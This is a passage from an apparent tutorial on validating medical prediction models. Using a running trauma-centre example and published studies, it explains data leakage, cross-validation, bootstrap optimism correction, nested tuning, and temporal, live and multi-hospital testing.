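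Personal models also need labelled recordings from every user. Brookshire and colleagues consider this a serious limitation for seizure detection and think a model that works on unseen patients is more realistic. A company that reports accuracy on later data from existing users has therefore not shown how accurate its device will be for a new user before it is tuned to that person.

### Quieter leaks

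Keeping each patient on one side of the split doesn't prevent leakage if researchers select predictors before splitting. Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured this leakage in blood samples from 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. They got an AUROC of 0.998 when they picked the 50 measurements most strongly related to the diagnosis in all 59 people and then cross-validated, but 0.711 when they picked the measurements afresh within each development part. When they instead picked the 50 most variable measurements, ignoring the diagnosis, the AUROC was about 0.5 in either order.

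The worst leaks involve the outcome. Imputation, which fills in missing values, usually does little harm when it uses the average of all patients, and the same is true of scaling. But many imputation methods use the outcome, and if researchers run one before splitting the data, the test patients' outcomes help determine the values filled in for their own missing predictors.

Oversampling before the split can be much worse. Researchers oversample when an outcome is rare, repeating those records to give the model more balanced examples. In the trauma data, with 30 deaths and 170 survivors, they might include each patient who died six times. If they then split the records 70:30 at random, the chance that all five other copies of a given test record are also in the test set is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Nearly every death in the test set would therefore have an identical copy in the development data.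 Rotated or recoloured copies of an image cause the same problem, so researchers should split first and make copies only within the development data.

Language models have created a new source of overlap, because researchers often put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text they give the model. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes an evaluation on recorded consultations with children. For 3 of the 21 recordings, the examples included another recording of the same patient. Test information also leaks when researchers choose settings by their test scores or pretrain a model on data that include the test patients.

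The hardest leaks to notice are in the predictors. Brookshire and colleagues recall a breast cancer competition in which the patient's ID number helped to predict who had cancer, perhaps because the organisers had combined data from different institutions. In the brain tumour collection, Vangala and colleagues trained a model on file properties such as image dimensions and file size. From these alone, it separated tumour from no-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. The images came from several sources with different mixes of diagnoses. Splitting the data by patient fixes neither problem, because the same clue is present in both the training and test data.

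Predictors recorded after the moment of prediction can also make a model look better than it is. If the trauma centre wants to predict death when a patient arrives, it can't use the length of the hospital stay or the total amount of blood transfused. Both are in the finished record, and both partly reflect whether the patient died. A model that uses them can score well under any split of the old records and then fail on new arrivals, because nobody knows the values yet. Researchers can prevent this by checking when staff recorded each predictor and dropping any entered after the moment of prediction.

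## What do cross-validation and the bootstrap add?

A single random split of the trauma centre's 200 patients, 30 of whom died, left too few patients to build a good model and too few to test it precisely. Cross-validation and the bootstrap use all 200 patients both to build the model and to test it. They take more computing, and it is harder to say what the resulting score refers to and how precise it is.

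### K-fold cross-validation

With k = 5, the centre would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the patients at random into five *folds* of 40.
2. Set one fold aside and build a model on the other 160 patients. Include every step that learns from patients, such as filling in missing values and choosing predictors.
3. Score this model on the 40 patients in the fold.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, so that each patient is a test patient exactly once.
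5. Average the five scores.
6. Build the final model on all 200 patients in the same way, and discard the five temporary models.

Collins and colleagues give 5 and 10 as the usual values of k and warn against picking the value that gives the best result. A larger k trains each temporary model on more patients, which makes it more like the final model, but requires fitting more models. At the extreme, in *leave-one-out cross-validation*, each fold is a single patient.

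*Stratified* cross-validation gives each fold its share of the deaths, here six. This matters most for rare outcomes. If only five of the 200 patients had died, a random fold would contain no deaths about a third of the time, and its AUROC could not be calculated.

*Grouped* cross-validation keeps all of a patient's records in one fold, which prevents the leak in record-wise splits. The leak can be small. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (2023) reports negligible differences between record-wise and patient-wise folds in data on 41,121 hospital visits by intensive-care patients. Wilimitis and Walsh suspect that too few patients had repeat visits for the choice of folds to matter, or that visits by the same patient had little in common.

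*Repeated* cross-validation reshuffles the patients into new folds several times and averages all the scores. According to *Estimating misclassification error* (2012), 10 to 30 repeats are generally accepted practice. Repeating makes the result depend less on how the patients happened to be divided, but the centre still has the same 200 patients, who may be unusual.

### Which model does the average describe?

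The centre will use a different model from the five temporary ones. Their average score describes how well the building procedure works when it builds a model from about 160 patients like these.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models built on many datasets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the final model. Ordinary least squares is the standard way to fit a linear formula to a quantity such as length of stay, and the proof assumes that the random errors in the data follow a bell curve.

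The proof relies on the classical result that, for a given set of predictor values, the formula's coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the formula's fitted values. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, and the final model's true error depends only on its coefficients. So if chance has given the centre a worse formula than usual, the cross-validated error gives no indication of it. The cross-validated error from a second centre, whose patients had identical predictor values but their own outcomes, would be just as informative about the first centre's model.

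The same holds for the bootstrap, and for a random split if the researchers refit the model on all the data afterwards. The distinction matters most when a model has many predictors relative to its number of patients. With few predictors and thousands of patients, it hardly matters, because every dataset gives nearly the same model.

A single split without refitting tests one particular model, but imprecisely. To make the estimate more precise, *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a weighted average of the model's own test score and the mean score over many other random splits. The model's own score gets more weight when its test set is large, and the mean gets more when models from different splits perform alike. In one test on bicycle rental data, this reduced the typical error of the estimate by about 5%, from roughly 2,045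 to between 1,925 and 1,940, where the true value was 17,665. The gain is modest, and the centre would have to use a model built on only part of its data.

### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

The bootstrap starts from the apparent performance, which is too good, and estimates how much to subtract. Collins and colleagues set out the procedure, which for the trauma centre looks like this:

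1. Build the model on all 200 patients and calculate its apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample by picking a patient at random 200 times, returning the patient to the pool after each draw. Some patients appear several times, and about 73 don't appear at all.
3. Build a new model on the bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original model building.
4. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original 200 patients. The difference is the optimism in this round.
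5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, preferably at least 500 times.
6. Subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance.

As a formula:

corrected performance = apparent performance − average of (score on bootstrap sample − score on original data)

Suppose the centre's model has an apparent AUROC of 0.86. Three invented rounds are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Round | AUROC on bootstrap sample | AUROC on original data | Optimism |
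|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The average optimism is 0.07, so the corrected AUROC is 0.86 − 0.07 = 0.79. This correction assumes that a bootstrap sample relates to the 200 patients roughly as the 200 patients relate to the wider population. Models fitted to bootstrap samples have an AUROC that is on average 0.07 higher on those samples than on the full dataset, so the model fitted to the full dataset probably has an AUROC about 0.07 higher on that dataset than it would on new patients.

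The centre uses the model from step 1 and discards the bootstrap models. It can also correct the calibration slope the same way. If the corrected slope is 0.8, multiplying the model's coefficients by 0.8 moves its extreme predicted risks closer to the average.

### Cost and accuracy

Five-fold cross-validation needs five model fits besides the final one, ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation need 100, and the bootstrap needs 500. For a logistic regression on 200 patients, all of these run quickly. Collins and colleagues say that k-fold cross-validation often performs about as well as the bootstrap. In their CRASH-2 simulation, the bootstrap estimate came closer to the true AUROC than the estimate from a random split did.

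Wilimitis and Walsh compared cross-validation with two other kinds of bootstrap. The *out-of-bag* bootstrap scores each model only on the patients missing from its sample, and the *0.632* bootstrap adjusts that score for bias by mixing in the apparent performance. For a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital, all the methods gave an AUROC of about 0.82. For a random forest that predicted length of stay, the average error was 2.4 days by cross-validation, 2.0 by the 0.632 bootstrap and 2.8 by the out-of-bag bootstrap. A random forest fits its own development patients very closely, so mixing in its apparent performance probably made the 0.632 estimate of error too low.

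The optimism correction has a similar weakness. In a dataset where half the patients have the outcome, a model that memorises its development patients and guesses for everyone else would have an apparent accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 50%. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so a model built on it would be right for those patients and for half of the rest, giving 82% accuracy on the original data. The estimated optimism would then be only 18 percentage points instead of 50, and the corrected accuracy would be 82%. Cross-validation would give about 50%. Either method works well for a regression with a moderate number of predictors, but cross-validation is safer for a model that fits its development patients almost perfectly.

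Researchers should not run cross-validation inside bootstrap samples, because copies of one patient can end up in different folds. *Estimating misclassification error* found that this combination consistently underestimated error rates, sometimes substantially, and recommended ordinary k-fold cross-validation instead.

### Why the winning setting scores too high

Researchers often choose a model's settings by trying many values and keeping those with the best cross-validated score. This is a reasonable way to choose settings, but that score is a biased estimate of how well the model will do on new patients.

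Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless settings on 50 patients, and each setting has a true accuracy of 50%. The measured accuracies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. If the settings' errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 50 + 2.5 × 7.1, or about 68%.

Real settings tend to make similar errors on the same patients, which reduces the inflation. If the scores of any two settings had a correlation of 0.75, the winning setting would average about 59%. Using more patients also reduces the inflation. With 5,000 patients and independent errors, the winning setting would score about 52%.

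Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated gene activity data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two groups of 20, with 6,000 measurements per sample and no real difference between the groups, so every classifier's true error rate was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier on at least 1,000 datasets and recorded the lowest cross-validated error each time. This error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which compares a sample with each group's average profile, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. For shrunken centroids, it was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

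The bias also appears with few settings and real data. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) tested a classifier with only two settings on 13 benchmark datasets. On all 13, tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating gave a lower error rate than tuning separately within each fold, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. On breast cancer data, the error rate was 26.3% with the first method and 27.5% with the second. Differences between competing algorithms are often no larger than that, so this bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

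Heavy tuning can also make the model itself worse. In simulated datasets of 64 cases, Cawley and Talbot found that the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps of tuning and then slowly rose. The cross-validated error kept falling throughout, so a researcher watching it would have had no reason to stop.

### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of model building and repeat it within every fold. If the trauma centre wants to compare 100 settings, it can do this:

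1. Divide the 200 patients into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining 160 patients into five inner folds of 32. Cross-validate all 100 settings on these and keep the best.
3. Build a model with that setting on all 160 patients.
4. Score it on the 40 patients in the outer fold, who played no part in choosing the setting.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and average the five scores.
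6. For the final model, choose a setting by ordinary cross-validation on all 200 patients, then build the model on all of them.

The outer folds may end up with different settings. This is acceptable because the score measures the whole procedure, including the tuning. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) notes that the statistician Stone described the method long before Varma and Simon measured how much it helps.

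On the pure-noise data, the nested error rate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, much closer to 50% than the 37.8% without nesting. Varma and Simon attributed the remaining difference to building each model on 39 samples instead of 40. But more samples can't improve a classifier on pure noise. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves its group with 19 samples against the other's 20, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer. When Varma and Simon added a real difference between the groups, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

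Ordinary five-fold cross-validation of 100 settings takes 500 model fits, while nesting (steps 1 to 5) takes 2,505. In large datasets, the extra computation may make little difference. When Wilimitis and Walsh predicted deaths in hospital, the AUROC was 0.814 with nesting and between 0.818 and 0.821 without it. All of these values were slightly below the AUROC on 8,224 visits they had withheld from the start, so tuning had not visibly inflated the score. They had far more visits than predictors and tried few settings. They recommend nesting when there are many predictors for the number of patients or many settings to compare.

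### Why the folds understate the uncertainty

Dividing the standard deviation of the five fold scores by the square root of five usually gives a standard error that is too small, because the folds are not independent. Any two of the trauma centre's temporary models share 120 of their 160 development patients, and the test patients in each fold are also development patients for the other four models.

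Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what the simple calculation misses. With n patients in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated error is

[σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n

Here σ² is the variance of the error for one patient, ω is the covariance between the errors for two patients in the same fold, and γ is the covariance for two patients in different folds. A calculation that treats the errors as independent keeps only σ²/n. Tiny correlations add up because there are so many pairs. If every pair of the 200 patients' errors had a correlation of 0.01, the bracket would equal σ² × (1 + 199 × 0.01), or about 3σ², and the true standard error would be 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

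A single run of cross-validation doesn't contain enough information to estimate all three quantities. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based on a single run can give an unbiased estimate of the variance for every kind of data. In their simulations, ignoring the correlations could bias the estimate by about as much as the variance itself. Reshuffling the folds and repeating the process doesn't solve the problem, because every repeat uses the same patients.

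Bates and colleagues show the practical effect in a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors. The confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. The researchers propose repeating cross-validation on many subsets of the data to get intervals with a miss rate closer to the intended one. They call this method "nested cross-validation", a name also used for a procedure that involves tuning, but theirs measures uncertainty and doesn't involve tuning.

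### Why do small studies report higher accuracies?

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) estimated that with about 100 brain scans, a cross-validated accuracy has a 5% chance of being at least 10 percentage points too high and the same chance of being at least 10 points too low. Testing a fixed model on 100 independent cases would still give a margin of error of about 7 points. The median sample size in the 642 brain imaging studies he collected was 89.

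When researchers publish only their better results, large errors don't cancel out across the literature. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 65% and only results of 75% or more are published. About 7% of studies with 50 test patients would reach 75% by luck, and practically none with 1,000 would. The published small studies would all overstate the method's accuracy.

Trying several analyses makes a lucky result more likely. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in half of the sessions, so that the true accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analyses. Their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but one reached 71% with only four.

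Published results often show the expected pattern, with smaller studies reporting better performance. A 2026 review, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, cites small psychiatric imaging studies with accuracies as high as 95%, while large studies of the same diagnostic question got 60–65%. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (2026), studies with up to 1,000 participants reported higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than larger ones. Heart sounds are an exception. According to *Coronary artery disease diagnosis with signal processing and machine learning* (2026), the accuracy of machine learning studies held steady or rose slightly as samples grew over the years, though the methods may also have improved.

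Luck and selective publication may not fully explain why larger studies report lower accuracy. Larger studies often recruit more varied patients and use more than one scanner, which can make prediction harder. Varoquaux acknowledges this but cites a study in which pooling scans from several sites improved the prediction of autism.

### The limits of a single source

All these methods assume that future patients will resemble those in the dataset. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (2003) states that, for gene tests, the relationship between gene activity and diagnosis must stay the same in future samples.

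Suppose staff at the trauma centre record blood pressure only after giving fluids, while staff at another hospital record it on arrival. The same reading then means something different at each hospital. Every fold and bootstrap sample from the trauma centre contains only readings taken after fluids, so resampling cannot show how the model would perform on readings taken on arrival. Holding out each hospital in turn could reveal the difference, but only if the dataset included hospitals of both kinds.

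Many published models have been tested only on data from a single source. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies, chosen to favour highly cited papers. The median accuracy was 95.3% among the 252 studies that reported accuracy, but only 20 of the 264 had tested a model on a different cohort, site or dataset. Performance was lower on the outside data in eight of ten within-study comparisons.

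## Does testing on later patients predict future performance?

A hospital uses a model only on patients who arrive after the development data end. A temporal split imitates this by testing the model on later patients, whereas random splits, cross-validation and the bootstrap mix patients from every year. The temporal score is usually a better guide to next year's performance than the score from a random split. However, it reflects only the changes that happened between the development and test periods, and it often comes from very few patients.

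### Building a temporal split

Suppose the trauma centre's 200 patients arrived from 2016 to 2025, at about 20 a year. Its researchers might develop the model on patients from 2016 to 2023 and test it on those from 2024 and 2025. A later cut-off would give a more up-to-date model but fewer test patients. They should choose the cut-off date before they see any scores. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers can try one period after another until they get a result they like, as they can with random seeds.

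Some patients will have records on both sides of the cut-off. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, had this problem with daily questionnaires that doctors filled in about intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They first assigned each patient to a set by the date of the patient's first record, which kept every patient in a single set. But a patient first seen in 2016 and readmitted in 2021 brought 2021 data into the development set, and the development and test periods overlapped by thirteen months. The researchers then kept only patients whose records all fell on one side of each cut-off, which excluded just 38 of 2,694 patients.

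In a clinic for a chronic disease, the same rule would remove many more patients, and probably the sicker ones. Researchers there could instead split each patient's record at the chosen date, since the clinic will also see returning patients. They should still report a separate score for new patients.

Outcomes also take time to occur. The trauma model predicts death within four weeks, so on 31 December 2023 nobody knows whether a patient who arrived on 20 December will survive that long. The development data should therefore stop about four weeks before the cut-off. The test data should stop four weeks before the centre extracts its records, or some patients who die within four weeks of arrival will count as survivors.

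The effect of unfinished outcomes can be hard to separate from real change. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted whether the eggs from one round of fertility treatment would lead to a live birth, including births from embryos frozen and transferred later. They counted the treatment as unsuccessful if frozen embryos remained at the end of the study. The live birth rate was 36.2% for treatments in 2019–2022 and 28.7% for those from January 2023 to June 2024. Patients in the later group had less time to return for their frozen embryos, so unfinished treatment may explain part of the fall.

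Finally, the researchers should freeze the rules that turn raw records into predictors and outcomes, such as lists of diagnosis codes, and any threshold for flagging patients. If the hospital introduces a new code after the cut-off, a model already in use would not recognise it, so translating the code with hindsight makes the test too easy. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting axillary reverse mapping*, a breast cancer study, froze its model and threshold and applied them unchanged to only 54 later patients. Sometimes no rule can make two periods match. Mannheim revised its questionnaire in August 2017, and the answers on suspected infection from before and after the revision are not comparable.

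### Rolling the cut-off forward

A single cut-off tests one model over one stretch of time. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, repeated the test at many cut-offs. Their framework, EMDOT, works like this:

1. Pick a year and pretend to put a model into use at the end of it.
2. Build the model on patients from that year and earlier, setting some aside for tuning and testing.
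3. Test it on the patients set aside from that year, then on all patients from each later year.
4. Move forward one year and start again.

Step 2 uses only the latest four years of data in the *sliding-window* version and all the data so far in the *all-history* version. The trauma centre would develop a model for use from the end of 2021 on patients from 2018–2021 with the sliding window, or from 2016–2021 with the full history. The full history adds older patients but is also larger. To separate the effect of recent data from the effect of more data, Zhou and colleagues also drew random samples from the full history that were the same size as the window.

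They applied the framework to six data sources, using months instead of years for the covid-19 data. For comparison, they also split each dataset at random, without regard to time.

| Data source | Outcome | Period | AUROC over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer registries (breast, colon and lung) | Survival for five years | 1975–2013 | Jumped around 1988; several models fell sharply around 2003 |
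| National US covid-19 cases in hospital | Death | 2020–2022 | Drifted up and down |
| Covid-19 patients of one Pennsylvania provider | Death within 90 days | 2020–2022 | Erratic at first, steadier once there were more patients |
| MIMIC-IV, a public intensive-care database | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | Roughly stable |
| US waiting list for liver transplants | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | Roughly stable |
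| MIMIC-CXR, a public chest X-ray database | 14 labels, mostly findings | 2010–2018 | Roughly stable |

The random-split scores were mostly higher than those of any model researchers could have built at the time. They aren't necessarily wrong for patients from those years, but the models were trained on patients from every period, including later ones, and often on more patients.

The fall in 2003 was caused by a change in the lung cancer data. In 1988 the registries began recording new fields on how far a cancer had spread, and models that used them improved sharply. The registries removed the fields in 2003. Sliding-window models trained only on patients with these fields then did much worse, while all-history models avoided the fall. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on patients from before 1988 had helped these models predict without the fields. A random split would have hidden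 the problem, because the training and test sets would both have included patients with and without the fields.

In other datasets too, training on all past data generally worked at least as well as training on a sliding window of recent data as models aged. In the intensive-care, transplant and X-ray data, the advantage came from having more patients, since it disappeared when the samples were the same size. The exception was the national covid-19 data, where recent data alone gave better models. That dataset had the most patients and the fewest predictors, and the disease was changing quickly.

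The ranking of simple and complex models also changed as the models aged. On the random splits, a neural network beat logistic regression in all three cancer datasets, by at most 0.006 in AUROC. Logistic regression overtook it once the models were about 30 years old for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. A hospital that refits its model every year could still prefer the neural network, but one that expects to use the same model for a decade has a reason to choose the simpler one. Boosted decision trees, a complex model that adds up many small trees, stayed ahead in the breast cancer and transplant data.

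The cancer models were trained on some outcomes that would not yet have been known. A model "put into use" in 1995, for example, learned from patients diagnosed up to 1995, but five-year survival for the most recent of them could not be known until 2000. A model actually built in 1995 would have had to rely on patients diagnosed by 1990, so its scores might have been lower still.

### Datasets that hide their dates

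Tests like these remain uncommon. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health accounted for time in their evaluations. One reason is that the people who prepare public datasets often remove or alter dates to protect patients' privacy.

MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) explains that this preserves the time between one patient's events but scrambles the order of different patients. Sorting patients by the shifted dates and dividing the list therefore produces a random split rather than a temporal one. MIMIC-IV also gives a true three-year range for each patient, and Zhou and colleagues used the middle of that range as the year. They acknowledge that this may have smoothed out real changes, so the stable results for the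 two MIMIC databases are weaker evidence than those for liver transplants.

The Paediatric Intensive Care (PIC) database, from a children's hospital in China, also uses random offsets. Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, say these offsets rule out a temporal split. Yet *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review, advises clinicians reading PIC-based papers to prefer those that test on later periods. Readers of such a paper should check how its researchers recovered the order of the patients.

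### Random and temporal splits of the same records

Three studies from 2026 each tried both kinds of split on a single set of records. Fu and colleagues used their fertility data. Raehse and colleagues used records from a children's hospital in Zurich to predict each day whether doctors would switch a child from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Fracarolli and Riezler predicted whether a doctor's answer to a question would change by the next day.

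| Task and model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, temporal split |
|---|---|---|
| Live birth, boosted trees (Fu and colleagues) | 0.762 | 0.712 |
| Antibiotic switch, logistic regression (Raehse and colleagues) | 0.847 | 0.780 |
| Antibiotic switch, boosted trees (Raehse and colleagues) | 0.797 | 0.756 |
| Antibiotic switch, recurrent neural network (Raehse and colleagues) | 0.838 | 0.743 |
| Antibiotic switch, simple neural network (Raehse and colleagues) | 0.547 | 0.583 |
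| Changed answer, lookup table (Fracarolli and Riezler) | 0.831 | 0.815 |

All but one of the scores were lower on later patients. The exception rose slightly, but it was barely better than chance under either split, so the rise means little. The recurrent network, which reads a patient's days in sequence, had the largest drop and went from second place to third. Rankings also changed in the EMDOT study, but doctors here made the switch on only about 1% of patient-days, so the order of these models is uncertain.

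The study with the largest known change in its patients had the smallest fall in score. The Mannheim development data ended in October 2019, and the test data began in December 2020, during the covid-19 pandemic. The share of records showing problems with the stomach or gut rose from 26.5% to 53.8%. The score probably fell so little because it depended mostly on which question the doctor was answering, since some answers change far more often than others. A table that ignored the patient entirely had an AUROC of 0.786 under the random split.

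In the fertility study, a shortage of development data can't explain the lower score, because the temporal split left more treatments for development (6,166) than the random one (5,441). The researchers also reported the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a prediction of 20% for an event that happens gives a squared difference of (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Lower Brier scores are better. The score was 0.185 under the random split and 0.196 under the temporal one, which looks like a small difference.

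The loss in performance looks larger when the model is compared with a forecast that gives every patient the same probability. Under the random split, 34.6% of treatments in the test set led to a birth, so predicting 34.6% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.346 × 0.654, or 0.226. The model's 0.185 is 18% better. In the later period, the rate was 28.7%, and predicting that for everyone would score 0.205. The model's 0.196 is only 4% better. Brier scores from periods with different outcome rates are therefore hard to compare directly. Neither score alone shows how much of the loss reflects a change in case mix.

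### Small groups of later patients

The trauma centre's test set from 2024 and 2025 would contain about 40 patients, about six of whom died. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a very similar test set in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transition to Functional Upper Limb Recovery*. They developed models on stroke patients admitted to a hospital in Seoul between 2010 and 2023 and tested them on patients from 2024 and 2025. For one outcome, recovery of basic arm movement, the test set had 40 patients, five of whom recovered.

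The AUROC for that outcome fell from 0.902 in cross-validation to 0.800 in the later patients. Five of the later patients recovered and 35 didn't, so each recovered patient accounts for a fifth of the 175 pairs used to calculate the AUROC. Ranking one of the five last instead of first would have lowered it by 0.2. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.56 to 1, which is compatible with either a serious decline or no decline.

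For the other two outcomes, the AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.958 in 60 later patients and from 0.867 to 0.888 in 61. Park and colleagues attribute the rises to chance, and the fall may be due to chance too. These figures come from an exploratory version of the models that used the total number of therapy sessions, which nobody knows at admission. The version that used only admission data had an AUROC of 0.823 for arm movement. Its calibration slope was 1.96 for that outcome and 4.60 for hand dexterity, which means the predicted probabilities were too close together, though the slopes are also imprecise with so few patients.

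Two other studies from 2026 got even better results on small groups of later patients. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* reports an AUROC of 0.884 in the development data and 0.955 in 187 later heart surgery patients, 18 of whom had the liver complication it predicts. *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports an AUROC of 1.000 for predicting dialysis in 120 later patients. Models rarely perform better on later patients, so a rise like the one in the first study is most likely luck. A perfect score is a reason to check whether one of the predictors reveals the outcome, a leak that splitting by date doesn't remove.

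### A silent live test

Even a large temporal split normally uses finished records for both periods, but a model in daily use has to work with whatever staff have entered so far. In a *silent test*, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its predictions from the staff, then waits for the outcomes.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a model on later patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model estimates each patient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. They had developed it on admissions from 2013 to 2017. On records from July 2019 to June 2020 from the hospital's research database, it had an AUROC of 0.778 and a Brier score of 0.163. From July 2020 to June 2021, it ran silently on live data covering 26,864 hospital stays and 188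 infections, and had an AUROC of 0.767 and a Brier score of 0.189.

A year had passed between these tests, and the data now came through a different *pipeline*, the chain of programs that extracts and prepares the records. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers waited until the second year's records had reached the research database, extracted the same hospital stays from there and ran the model again.

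| Period and pipeline | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of time, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the pipeline. The AUROC rose by 0.005 with time and fell by 0.016 with the change of pipeline, so the pipeline accounts for the whole loss in AUROC. The Brier score, in contrast, worsened by 0.023 with time and by only 0.003 with the pipeline. The paper's summary attributes the gap to the pipeline, which is right for the model's ranking of patients but not for the size of its risk scores.

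Those risk scores were poor estimates of probability in both years. Only 0.7% of patients in the second year became infected, so predicting 0.7% for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. Because nearly all patients stayed uninfected, the Brier score mostly measures how high those patients' risk scores were, and those scores rose in the second year. At a threshold fixed in advance, the share of flagged patients who had the infection fell from 3.6% in the first test to 2.6% in the live test.

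The two pipelines differed mainly in timing. Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, while the live system used data less than eight hours old, some of which staff would later complete or correct. Medication histories mattered most. In the first half of the year, replacing the live version with the research version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days.

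All of these AUROC differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and the pipeline's share was not statistically significant either. One hospital's result can't establish that pipelines usually matter more than time, but it does show how a temporal split can miss a loss caused by the pipeline. Using the research database alone, the researchers would have measured an AUROC of 0.783 for the second year and concluded that the model was ranking patients as well as before.

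### Should developers hold back the newest data?

Collins and colleagues object to temporal splits during model building partly because they leave less data for development. They also argue that a model developed on the older period may not reflect current patients and care, while one developed on the newer period can be tested only on past patients. Either choice makes it harder to study how risk changes over time and to account for those changes in the model.

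They prefer to use all the data and deal with change in other ways, for instance by updating the model regularly. Another option is *temporal recalibration*, which estimates the effects of the predictors from all years but the baseline risk from only the most recent ones. The trauma centre could estimate the effects of age and blood pressure from all ten years and set the overall level of risk from 2024 and 2025. If treatment had improved, this would bring the average prediction down to the current death rate. Recalibration would not help with a predictor that has disappeared or changed its meaning, like the fields in the cancer registries.

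Other researchers see the temporal split as the stronger test. Hsu, Jhu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features*, built a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Taipei from 2016 to 2019 and tested it again on visits from 2020 to 2022. They chose this split over cross-validation and cited the 2015 TRIPOD guidance in support. Karel Moons, that guidance's first author, also co-wrote the 2024 advice against temporal splits. In Taipei, the share of visits followed by a high-risk return visit rose from 0.11% in the first period to 0.2% in the second, a change that cross-validation within the first period could not have tested.

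Collins and colleagues are mainly concerned with which patients should be used to build the final model, and Hsu and colleagues with which patients should be used to measure performance. Researchers can satisfy both by testing on the later period and then refitting the model on all the data with the same procedure, so that the newest patients contribute to the model doctors will use.

As with any refit, the final model is untested, and the test score comes from a previous version trained only on earlier patients. Adding newer data usually helps, but not always. A lung cancer model refitted soon after 1988 would have relied on the new fields, and a test on earlier patients could not have shown what would happen when the registries dropped those fields. A rolling evaluation reduces this uncertainty by repeating the refitting and testing many times, which shows how often a refitted model performs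 worse than expected. It still can't measure the effect of a kind of change that has never happened in the data, so a hospital has to keep checking the model after it starts using it.

With large datasets, a rolling evaluation followed by a refit on all the data is therefore better than a single temporal split or no temporal split. The trauma centre is too small for this, because at three deaths a year it would need more than 30 years to record the 100 deaths that Steyerberg treats as the minimum for a meaningful test. It would do better to use resampling and seek more patients from other hospitals.

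## How can data from several hospitals show whether a model will travel?

Suppose the trauma centre's researchers obtain records from six larger hospitals, each with about 1,300 injured patients, 200 of whom died. They now have enough deaths for a meaningful test, and they can measure how well a model performs at a hospital whose data were not used to develop it.

### Holding out some of the hospitals

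In a geographic split, the researchers might develop the model at four of the hospitals and test it at the other two. All of a hospital's patients stay on the same side of the split, so the model can't benefit in testing from having learned that hospital's practices, such as when staff measure blood pressure.

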